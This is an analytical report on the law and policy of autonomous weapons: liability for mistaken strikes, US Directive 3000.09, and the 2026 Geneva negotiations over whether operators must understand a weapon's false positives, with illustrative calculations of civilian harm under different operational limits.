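An honest mistake is a false belief the person really held, and it can still be negligent if a careful person would have checked. A reckless person knows of the risk and takes it anyway. Moyes's case can be any of these, depending on what the commander knew.

| What the commander did | War crime by the commander? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Asked what else would match and received a well-tested answer that turned out to be wrong | No | Probably not, if everyone did all that was feasible |
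| Never asked, although the answer was easy to get | No, on Heller's account | Yes, of the duty to verify |
| Knew that civilian vehicles might match and attacked without checking | Possibly | Yes |
| Knew that the weapon was virtually certain to strike civilian vehicles unlawfully | Yes | Yes |

Heller explains that an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out the state of mind that a war crime requires. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, sincerely believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, but recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law. An army can still discipline a negligent officer under its own rules.

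In one of Heller's examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller says a court could not convict the officer but could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That conviction seems less certain than he suggests, because aiding a crime normally requires someone else to have committed one, and the officer did not. The officer's superiors would not be liable either, since commanders are liable only for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Heller responds to critics of such gaps in liability that they also exist when human soldiers make mistakes. He adds that operators could hardly claim ignorance if they kept using a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably.

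Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. A victim's government must show that the other side broke a rule, such as by failing to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not have to prove that any individual committed a crime.

The state may also have known more than the person who fired. The American inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent, but the US Army had test results showing that Patriot mislabelled aircraft, and it could feasibly have told its crews. The Tornado was an allied military aircraft, so the rules on civilian objects did not apply to it. If the same thing happened to an airliner, a lawyer could argue that the state was at fault even though the crew was blameless.

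### What a weapons review can tell later users

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges member states to review each new weapon and decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the normal or expected ways of using the weapon. They would have to reject a weapon that nobody could aim at a military objective and, according to the ICRC, one whose results users cannot understand or predict.

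A favourable review therefore establishes only that the weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, which leaves open whether switching it on tomorrow beside a particular road would be lawful. The reviewers do not know how many lorries use that road, whether the enemy has changed its camouflage or how long the commander will leave the weapon on. If they approved the engine-heat weapon for use against tanks in an empty desert, their approval would be correct but of no use to a commander in a farming district. It could do harm if the commander heard only that lawyers had cleared the weapon.

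Besides approving or rejecting a weapon, reviewers could give later users a list of the civilian objects that testers tried, how often the weapon wrongly matched each one, and in what conditions. They could also turn the error rate into a limit that a commander can check. The weapon in the first section wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. If an area held at most two and a half civilian vehicles for every military one, no more than 5 per cent of the weapon's strikes there would be wrong on average. The law does not set a maximum share of wrong strikes, so the army would have to choose one and defend it.

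A review also covers only the version of the weapon the reviewers examined, and the ICRC includes changes from machine learning among the reasons to repeat the review. A user who receives a software update therefore needs to know whether the reviewers saw the new version and whether the list of what the weapon matches is still correct.

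## The United States directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The law of war leaves each army to work out what its operators must learn about a particular weapon. The US armed forces do this mainly through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous weapons from design to use in battle, whether or not they contain AI. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, so it does not cover the simplest autonomous weapons.

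### The version in force

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012, made small changes in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flowchart and a working group to support reviews, but according to Breaking Defense (2023) it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. After the Geneva talks in early September, Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report, reported that officials were still revising the directive. No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026, so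 as far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 directive is still in force.

### From testing to training

The directive requires every system to undergo realistic trials that give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test again when the software changes. Once a weapon is in service, the force that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, such as a move from desert to farmland.

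The directive's wording is specific about the enemy but leaves open what else should be on the test range. A manufacturer could test the engine-heat weapon against decoys, jamming and camouflaged tanks without ever driving a civilian lorry past it. The directive doesn't state that a realistic environment includes traffic, though a strict tester would object that it does.

A weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. This keeps a drone from moving on to search the next valley. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so whether the limits are adequate depends on the commander's reasons for choosing them. The road in the first section had 20 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, with 100 more arriving every hour. A commander who wanted no more than a third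 of the strikes there to be wrong would have to switch the weapon off after two and three-quarter hours. A commander who did not know that civilian vehicles could match the activation conditions might set it to run for eighteen hours and still comply with this provision.

The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements, which include force used against objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. An unintended strike on a bus would count. The definition of failure makes this less clear, because it begins with a system that does not perform "as intended or designed", and a heat sensor that reacts to a bus is working as designed. But the Department of Defense then explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. The directive does not set an acceptable level, but it makes the under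 secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

The directive sets three requirements for the controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, for example by seeing which actions they must take and which the system will take. The controls must also give clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear steps for switching functions on and off. These requirements address causes of past errors. A Patriot display that showed "a ready launcher will fire at once" might have saved Nathan White, if Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right. Clear status feedback might also have shown the operator near Tehran that his launcher was misaligned. Neither kind of display would show an operator which civilian objects fit the target profile.

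The armed forces must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, and must review that training periodically. The training must ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

### Must the operator know what else will match?

The table puts each requirement to the case of the commander who does not know that civilian engines trigger the weapon.

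| Requirement | Who must act on it | Would the commander find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic trials | Testers | Only if they try civilian vehicles and pass on the results |
| Limits of time and area | Designers | No |
| Clear controls and status feedback | Designers | No |
| Technology that "relevant personnel" can explain | Designers | Only if the commander counts as relevant |
| A design and plan of use that account for "risks to non-targets" | Senior officials, before development | Not necessarily, since nothing obliges them to pass it on |
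| Training in capabilities and limitations | The armed forces | Yes, if trainers treat false positives as a limitation |

The directive therefore requires operators to know how the weapon works and where its limits lie, but it does not expressly require them to know which unintended objects will match its activation conditions. A sensible trainer would count striking buses as a limitation, but another could cover heavy rain, jamming and battery life, never mention buses, and plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

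The provision on non-targets comes closest to covering what operators need to know about misidentification, but reviewers must check it before formal development, when the weapon may be little more than a design. The separate list of checks before fielding does not repeat it, although testers should have found out by then what the weapon actually matches.

The directive also requires users to follow the law of war, so they must still verify targets, but there may be no prepared answer for a commander who asks what besides the intended targets will meet the weapon's activation conditions. Adding a sentence to the training paragraph could fix this by requiring instructors to teach which false positives occurred in tests and what the tests did not cover.

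### Who must approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. It is a matter of judgement whether retraining a neural network on a month of new images makes a substantial difference.

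Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking equipment;
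- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

They must still meet the rules on testing, controls and training. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review.

The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, but intended use does not reliably predict what will trigger it. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have qualified for the second exemption, yet a Tornado jet met their activation conditions.

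The first exemption raises a similar problem. A "specific target group" is one such as a particular formation of tanks, not tanks in general. But some missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that their sensors will detect only the targets the operator selected. That classification depends on someone knowing what else the sensors might detect.

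Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for and attack them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, nearly 10,000 times the area that one BONUS submunition searches. The drones would in effect be searching for anything that looks like a tank, rather than for the formation the operator chose.

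Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2022, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review under the 2012 directive (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months whether any weapon had gone through the review but got no clear answer. So there is no public example of what officials accept as enough attention to "risks to non-targets".

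### Judgement across the whole engagement

Deveraux argues in his January 2026 monograph, *A Human-Centric Framework*, that the directive concentrates on developing weapons and gives too little guidance on using them. He also objects to the usual debate about whether a human is "in the loop", because it covers only what happens after someone activates the weapon. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view they are always in control. He wants policy to define proper human judgement throughout that process, under four headings.

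1. **Certification.** The armed forces would train and certify the people who plan for and use these weapons, with a recognised qualification and one organisation in charge of the subject.
2. **Authority.** A lawful plan prepared by certified staff would count as the human judgement needed to launch. Deveraux warns against keeping that authority at too high a level.
3. **Restrictions.** Policy could limit the kinds of target and situation. Beyond that, a checklist would make each unit set restrictions to suit its mission.
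4. **Accountability.** Units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and share the lessons through something like the military's database of aviation accidents.

The emphasis on planning makes sense because that is when a commander has time to consider what else will match the weapon's activation conditions. But the claim that humans are always in control goes too far. Moyes's commander chooses the weapon, the mission, the place and the time, but does not choose to hit a bus. Certified staff could make the same mistake if their course covered only the weapon's purpose. The proposal would solve the problem if certification covered the weapon's known false positives and the checklist required staff to identify which of them were in the area.

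In *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report for the American research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis argued that human control over the final decision does not by itself prevent inadvertent engagements, because people also strike civilians and friendly forces by mistake. The two airliner shootdowns support his argument. Lewis looked for safeguards across the wider targeting process, not just at the moment of firing.

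In 2021, the Center for a New American Security published principles by Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat. Under the principles, human commanders and operators remain responsible for that use. This responsibility gives commanders a strong reason to ask about false positives, though they still have to get the answer from testers.

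### The case for flexible standards

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level varies with the surroundings. There is a good military argument for leaving the levels undefined. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a unit watching a parked lorry may have an hour, and a rule strict enough for the unit could prevent the crew from stopping the missile in time.

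The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine adds that the speed of future war and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines.

These arguments justify flexibility about when a person must approve a strike, but they are much less convincing about what that person must know, because a missile-defence crew can learn weeks in advance which aircraft resemble a missile. Secrecy is a better objection, since an enemy who obtained a list of false positives could use it to design decoys. But armies already protect the details of their sensors, and they could classify the list while still teaching it to crews.

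Britain has a comparable rule, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. Including outputs is useful because a wrong match is an output, but "relevant" and "appropriately" are as open to interpretation as the American wording. The British rule covers AI of every kind, from weapons to office software, whereas the American one covers autonomy in weapons. A weapon that detects engine heat using a simple fixed threshold would come under the American directive but not under JSP 936, though Britain's other rules on weapons would still apply.

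### Can the Pentagon enforce its own rules?

Critics worry that the department checks its own compliance, mostly out of public view. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic urged it to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. They also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in drone strikes.

An audit in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gave some support to these worries. Auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the Pentagon's "responsible AI" guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches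 the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

The answers are a bad sign because the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy and requires monitoring after fielding. However, the guidelines are separate from the directive, and ten projects are too few to represent the rest. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

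The presidential order to revise the directive has added to the concern. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, asked how a rewrite in 90 days would guard against friendly fire and harm to civilians. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The order calls for rigorous testing, training in how to use AI, and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". How well the revised directive guards against misidentification will depend heavily on whether officials consider a trial with civilian lorries one of those barriers.

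Congress could make parts of the directive law. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement, along with supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House version was vaguer, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that record included what weapons had mistaken for targets, trainers could show crews actual misidentifications, including those that someone caught in time.

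## The Geneva negotiations on requiring operator understanding

While the American directive binds only US forces, states meeting in Geneva have tried to agree on rules for every country's forces under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Amended Protocol II regulates mines. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and they decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online summary of the talks, dates the first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons to 2013.

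None of the eleven guiding principles that the expert group adopted in 2019 requires an operator to understand the weapon, though the group's report that year listed "unintended engagements" among the risks states should consider. The 2023 report added training for operators and limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. From 2024 the group worked on a draft called the "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

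### The December 2025 draft

By its 18 December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) explicitly said that states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its "anticipated effects in different circumstances, are understood". They would do this by testing the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and by training and instructing its operators and their chain of command.

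The words about effects in different circumstances are the most useful part. A commander who understood what the engine-heat weapon does both in an empty desert and near a market town would know that it could attack buses. The American training rule does not mention effects, which makes it easier for an instructor to leave out that risk.

The draft did not say who must understand the weapon, so a government could argue that a well-informed test team was enough. It covered only effects that someone had anticipated, which left out cases like the milk tanker that no tester thought to try. It also used the word "should", which made the whole provision advisory.

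The draft also called for understandable interfaces, guidance and training to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. It called on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, make sure weapons can be deactivated, and use them only against "military objects".

One provision went beyond advice and prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Moyes's commander did not anticipate the weapon's effects because he or she did not know that civilian engines match, but a tester could have. If "cannot" means that nobody could anticipate the effects, the provision would not have stopped the commander. The United States called the provision unclear and said that existing prohibitions already covered it.

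### The July 2026 draft

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Its paragraph 39(c) covered predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the December draft had not named. An unofficial automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), records a Pakistani delegate explaining these terms on 2 September. The delegate said that predictability lets a user anticipate what the weapon will do, and reliability means that it does so consistently. Traceability and explainability let investigators establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

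The July draft, however, omitted the limit on targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and treated this limit as the same as the one in the December draft. The December wording was looser, because a bus might count as a "military object" while it was carrying soldiers.

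The ICRC also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or touch triggers them, and any whose target profile represents people. It thought that in almost any realistic battle, such weapons would put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk of unlawful attack.

The difference in wording between these two proposals matters for false positives. The one about people describes the conditions that activate the weapon, while the one about objects reads most naturally as a rule about what the weapon is meant to target. An army could intend the engine-heat weapon only for tanks, which are military by nature, and claim to comply even when it hit buses. The ICRC could close this gap by writing the second rule like the first, so that it covered whatever can trigger the weapon in the place of use. Every target profile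 is an approximation, so the rule could not require perfect identification. It would need either an accepted error rate or a duty to use the weapon only where civilian objects that match the profile are unlikely to be present.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

On 2 September the United States objected to any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and said the law of war contained no such norm. It proposed instead that states ensure, through testing, that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "can be understood". The American version left out the clause on training, which the delegate said other paragraphs already covered.

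The next morning the chair presented a revised draft that also required only that understanding be possible. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

That wording seems to have survived in the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which it adopted early on 5 September after stopping the clock so that the session formally ended on the 4th. Presenting the report to a preparatory committee the following week, In den Bosch said it required that the "use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

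The change of one verb makes the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose a test report lists buses among the engine-heat weapon's false positives, but nobody sends it to the commander. The weapon's effects can be understood, even though the commander who switches it on does not understand them. Something similar happened with Patriot's test results before 2003.

The chair had a point, since no government can guarantee what a tired operator will grasp or remember. But a government can test operators, for instance by asking them to predict which of forty vehicles a weapon would strike, and bar those who fail from operating it. Softer wording would also have solved the problem. Türkiye had asked for "endeavor to ensure" in the paragraph on legal reviews, and the same phrase here would have required governments only to try to ensure that operators understand.

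The American objection also had some merit. Operators need to understand a weapon to attack lawfully, and Pakistan and Ireland were willing to write that purpose into the text. Linking the two might even help, because a user can hardly verify a target without knowing what else would match.

Another American proposal came closer to describing the problem than anything in the December draft. Under it, states would reduce unintended bias that may increase the risk that a weapon will "identify, select, and engage civilians or civilian objects". The proposal covered bias in data, AI models and "other technological components", which presumably include a plain heat sensor.

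### The four reliability terms

Paragraph 39(c) met more resistance. Russia said that its concepts were unclear and offered to help define them. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but thought that "explainable" and "traceable" had no common interpretation. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems, and that a literal reading would require a guarantee nobody could give for any complex system. France supported the terms but wanted "adequately" in front of them because full explainability may be impossible or unnecessary. Learned target profiles are a clear example of something that may not be fully explainable.

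That afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript, Britain suggested that the text refer simply to explainability, because engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that they can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output.

By the next afternoon, the draft no longer included "explainable", and the United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole subparagraph. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland asked how an army could comply with the law if it could not predict a weapon's effects. A speaker from Nottingham University read one-sentence definitions of all four terms, which suggests that the lack of definitions could be solved. Pakistan said that nobody was seeking absolute predictability and that it would consider any qualifier.

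| Text | On understanding | On the four terms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | None |
| 7 July 2026 | States still to ensure understanding | All four |
| 3 September 2026 | Understanding must be possible | "Explainable" removed, the other three kept |
| Adopted report | Understanding must be possible | None |

Human Rights Watch, the source for the last entry in the table, reports that the final version removed all four. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

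For false positives, some of these losses matter more than others. A weapon can be predictable and reliable but still unselective. The engine-heat weapon, for example, strikes every hot engine it finds. Predictability helps because the commander can know in advance that the weapon will do this. Explainability matters less to an operator than a tested list of objects that match the target profile, which is useful even when engineers can't explain why a particular object, such as a milk tanker, is on it.

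Traceability may be the most serious loss. The next crew can best learn about a weapon's false positives from records of what it matched, and armies have few such records from drones that lose contact and destroy themselves. A strict traceability rule would have been hard for those drones to meet.

Good testing could partly make up for this, but states also disagreed about how to describe it. The chair had dropped "realistic" from the phrase about simulations because it seemed ambiguous, and he did not want to suggest that armies could use a battlefield as a test range. Ireland replied that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC suggested simulations that are, as far as feasible, representative of the expected surroundings. None of these wordings mentions civilian traffic, although a representative simulation of a farming district should include tractors.

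### A "specific group of targets"

The text's requirements apply only to weapons that count as autonomous. The definition in paragraph 25 excludes weapons that strike targets a person has chosen, so the scope of the requirements depends heavily on what counts as choosing a target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes as striking how little attention the group paid to the meaning of target selection, after two years of debate over whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage".

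The chair proposed to exclude weapons directed at a "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Panama and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained the difference in a session early that week, according to the United Nations transcript. In a "group of specific targets", a person has determined each target. The phrase "specific group of targets" could allow the weapon to pick out individual targets within a broader category.

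For example, the phrase "all the tanks in this valley" names one definite group, but nobody has identified its members. The weapon's target profile determines which objects belong, so a bus that matches the profile is in effect included. If specifying a group this way counted as a human choice of target, a weapon searching for anything that looks like a tank would fall outside the definition and therefore outside the provisions on understanding.

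The difference can be large. Suppose a scout marks 20 tanks in a valley that also holds 2,000 civilian vehicles. If the weapon tracks those same 20 tanks without a break, the number of civilian vehicles hardly matters. If it instead searches the valley for the group, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent gives 40 wrong matches.

South Korea thought that a shared understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets" would be enough, and the group took that approach. It kept the phrase in the text, and before the adoption the chair put on record the reading described in the first section, that the attackers must have determined the group of targets themselves. This answers Bangladesh's objection as long as governments respect the record, but a government that wanted a wide exclusion could still cite the text's wording.

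Ireland and Brazil also worried about time. Ireland said that the operator's assessment of the target "degrades" the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. A formation that a scout saw at noon may have scattered among civilian traffic by one o'clock, and the weapon then has to rely on its target profile instead. Brazil therefore wanted to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair's statement specifies who must determine the group but not how long that determination remains valid.

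### Treaty or political declaration

By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on legally binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the 128 parties to the convention, but a majority is not enough to adopt a decision there. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a treaty in 2027. Austria told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

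The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted the provisions on understanding to become law. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement from the March session, the group asked states to delete the words that distinguish those provisions from states' legal obligations. It also wants a treaty that would require measures for human control, prohibit weapons that armies cannot use in line with those measures, and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

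Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and would let each state decide the forms of human control. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after stating that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

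The group's report left the next step to the review conference in November 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, it recommended that the conference endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of an instrument, and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Supporters of a treaty can therefore build on the elements, while opponents can still press for a political declaration. A sentence about what operators can understand would remain advice in a declaration, but treaty negotiators could turn it into a duty to test weapons against civilian objects and teach crews the results.

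Amended Protocol II is a precedent for that much detail. Ireland pointed out that it contains technical specifications for mines that general law does not prescribe, and argued that the law of war is "a floor, not a ceiling". The protocol sets a failure rate for a mine's self-destruct mechanism, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly set a minimum number of civilian vehicles for a test.

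France and the United States both named questions that the September report had left unsettled, including when an army must review a modified weapon again. France also named two others, whether a weapon may change its own mission parameters and what the technical content of tests should be. Each of these questions affects whether a list of false positives is still correct when an operator relies on it.

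### What the proposed limits would do about false positives

Whatever its legal status, an instrument would also have to deal with the operational limits in the December draft. A rough test of these limits is the road from the first section, with 20 military vehicles, 200 civilian ones and 100 more arriving every hour. The weapon's detection and false-positive rates are again 95 and 2 per cent. In this example, it first strikes the matches already there, in random order, and then those that arrive. The choices in the second column are invented.

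| Limit | How the commander applies it | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The weapon runs for 18 hours | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| Target type | Tanks only, with the same sensor and threshold | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| Area | Leaves out a stretch with 2 of the military vehicles and three-quarters of the civilian traffic | 17 | 10 | 37% |
| Duration | One hour | 19 | 6 | 24% |
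| Number of strikes | Ten | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| Deactivation | Someone notices a wrong strike and switches the weapon off after three hours | 19 | 10 | 34% |

The limit on target type does not reduce false positives here because it changes what the commander intends to strike without changing what triggers the sensor. It does prevent a different error, a strike on a requisitioned bus that has returned to civilian use. To reduce false positives, the limit would have to apply to the target profile, for example by ruling out engine heat as the only trigger on a road with civilian traffic.

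A smaller area helps if the commander knows where the civilians are. If the commander had simply cut the area in half, with the traffic spread evenly, the weapon would have hit half as many vehicles of both kinds, and 68 per cent of those hit would still have been the wrong kind. The limit also works only if the weapon can determine its own position, which is doubtful for a drone flying a long way without satellite navigation.

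Of the five, a limit on duration requires the least knowledge from the commander, who can set a timer without a map of the traffic or an understanding of the sensor. It protects vehicles that would arrive after the time limit, but not those already on the road at the start, which included 4 of the 6 civilian vehicles hit in the first hour.

A cap on strikes does well in the table mainly because the weapon uses up its ten strikes while the road is still quiet. It also misses more than half of the military vehicles. If 2,000 civilian vehicles had been there from the beginning, about 7 of the 10 strikes would have hit civilian vehicles. The cap would still be worth having if it forced a pause for someone to check the results, because with errors that frequent, even the first five strikes would almost certainly include a civilian vehicle.

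By September the chair's text referred to the "scale" of operations, and IHLYI, an observer organisation, asked to restore the reference to the number of engagements. A number is easier to check, since a commander can call almost any operation limited in scale.

Deactivation depends on someone noticing that the weapon is hitting the wrong things. On this road, it hits about two more civilian vehicles for each hour of delay. A BONUS submunition acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive the order. Under the December draft, such weapons could have a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead. In practice, this mechanism limits how long the weapon operates, and how well it works depends on the time someone set before launch.

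Stop Killer Robots warned on 3 September that the revised text could be read as offering an "optional menu" of measures. A state could then adopt only the limit on target type, leave its sensor unchanged, and still hit the same 40 civilian vehicles on this road.
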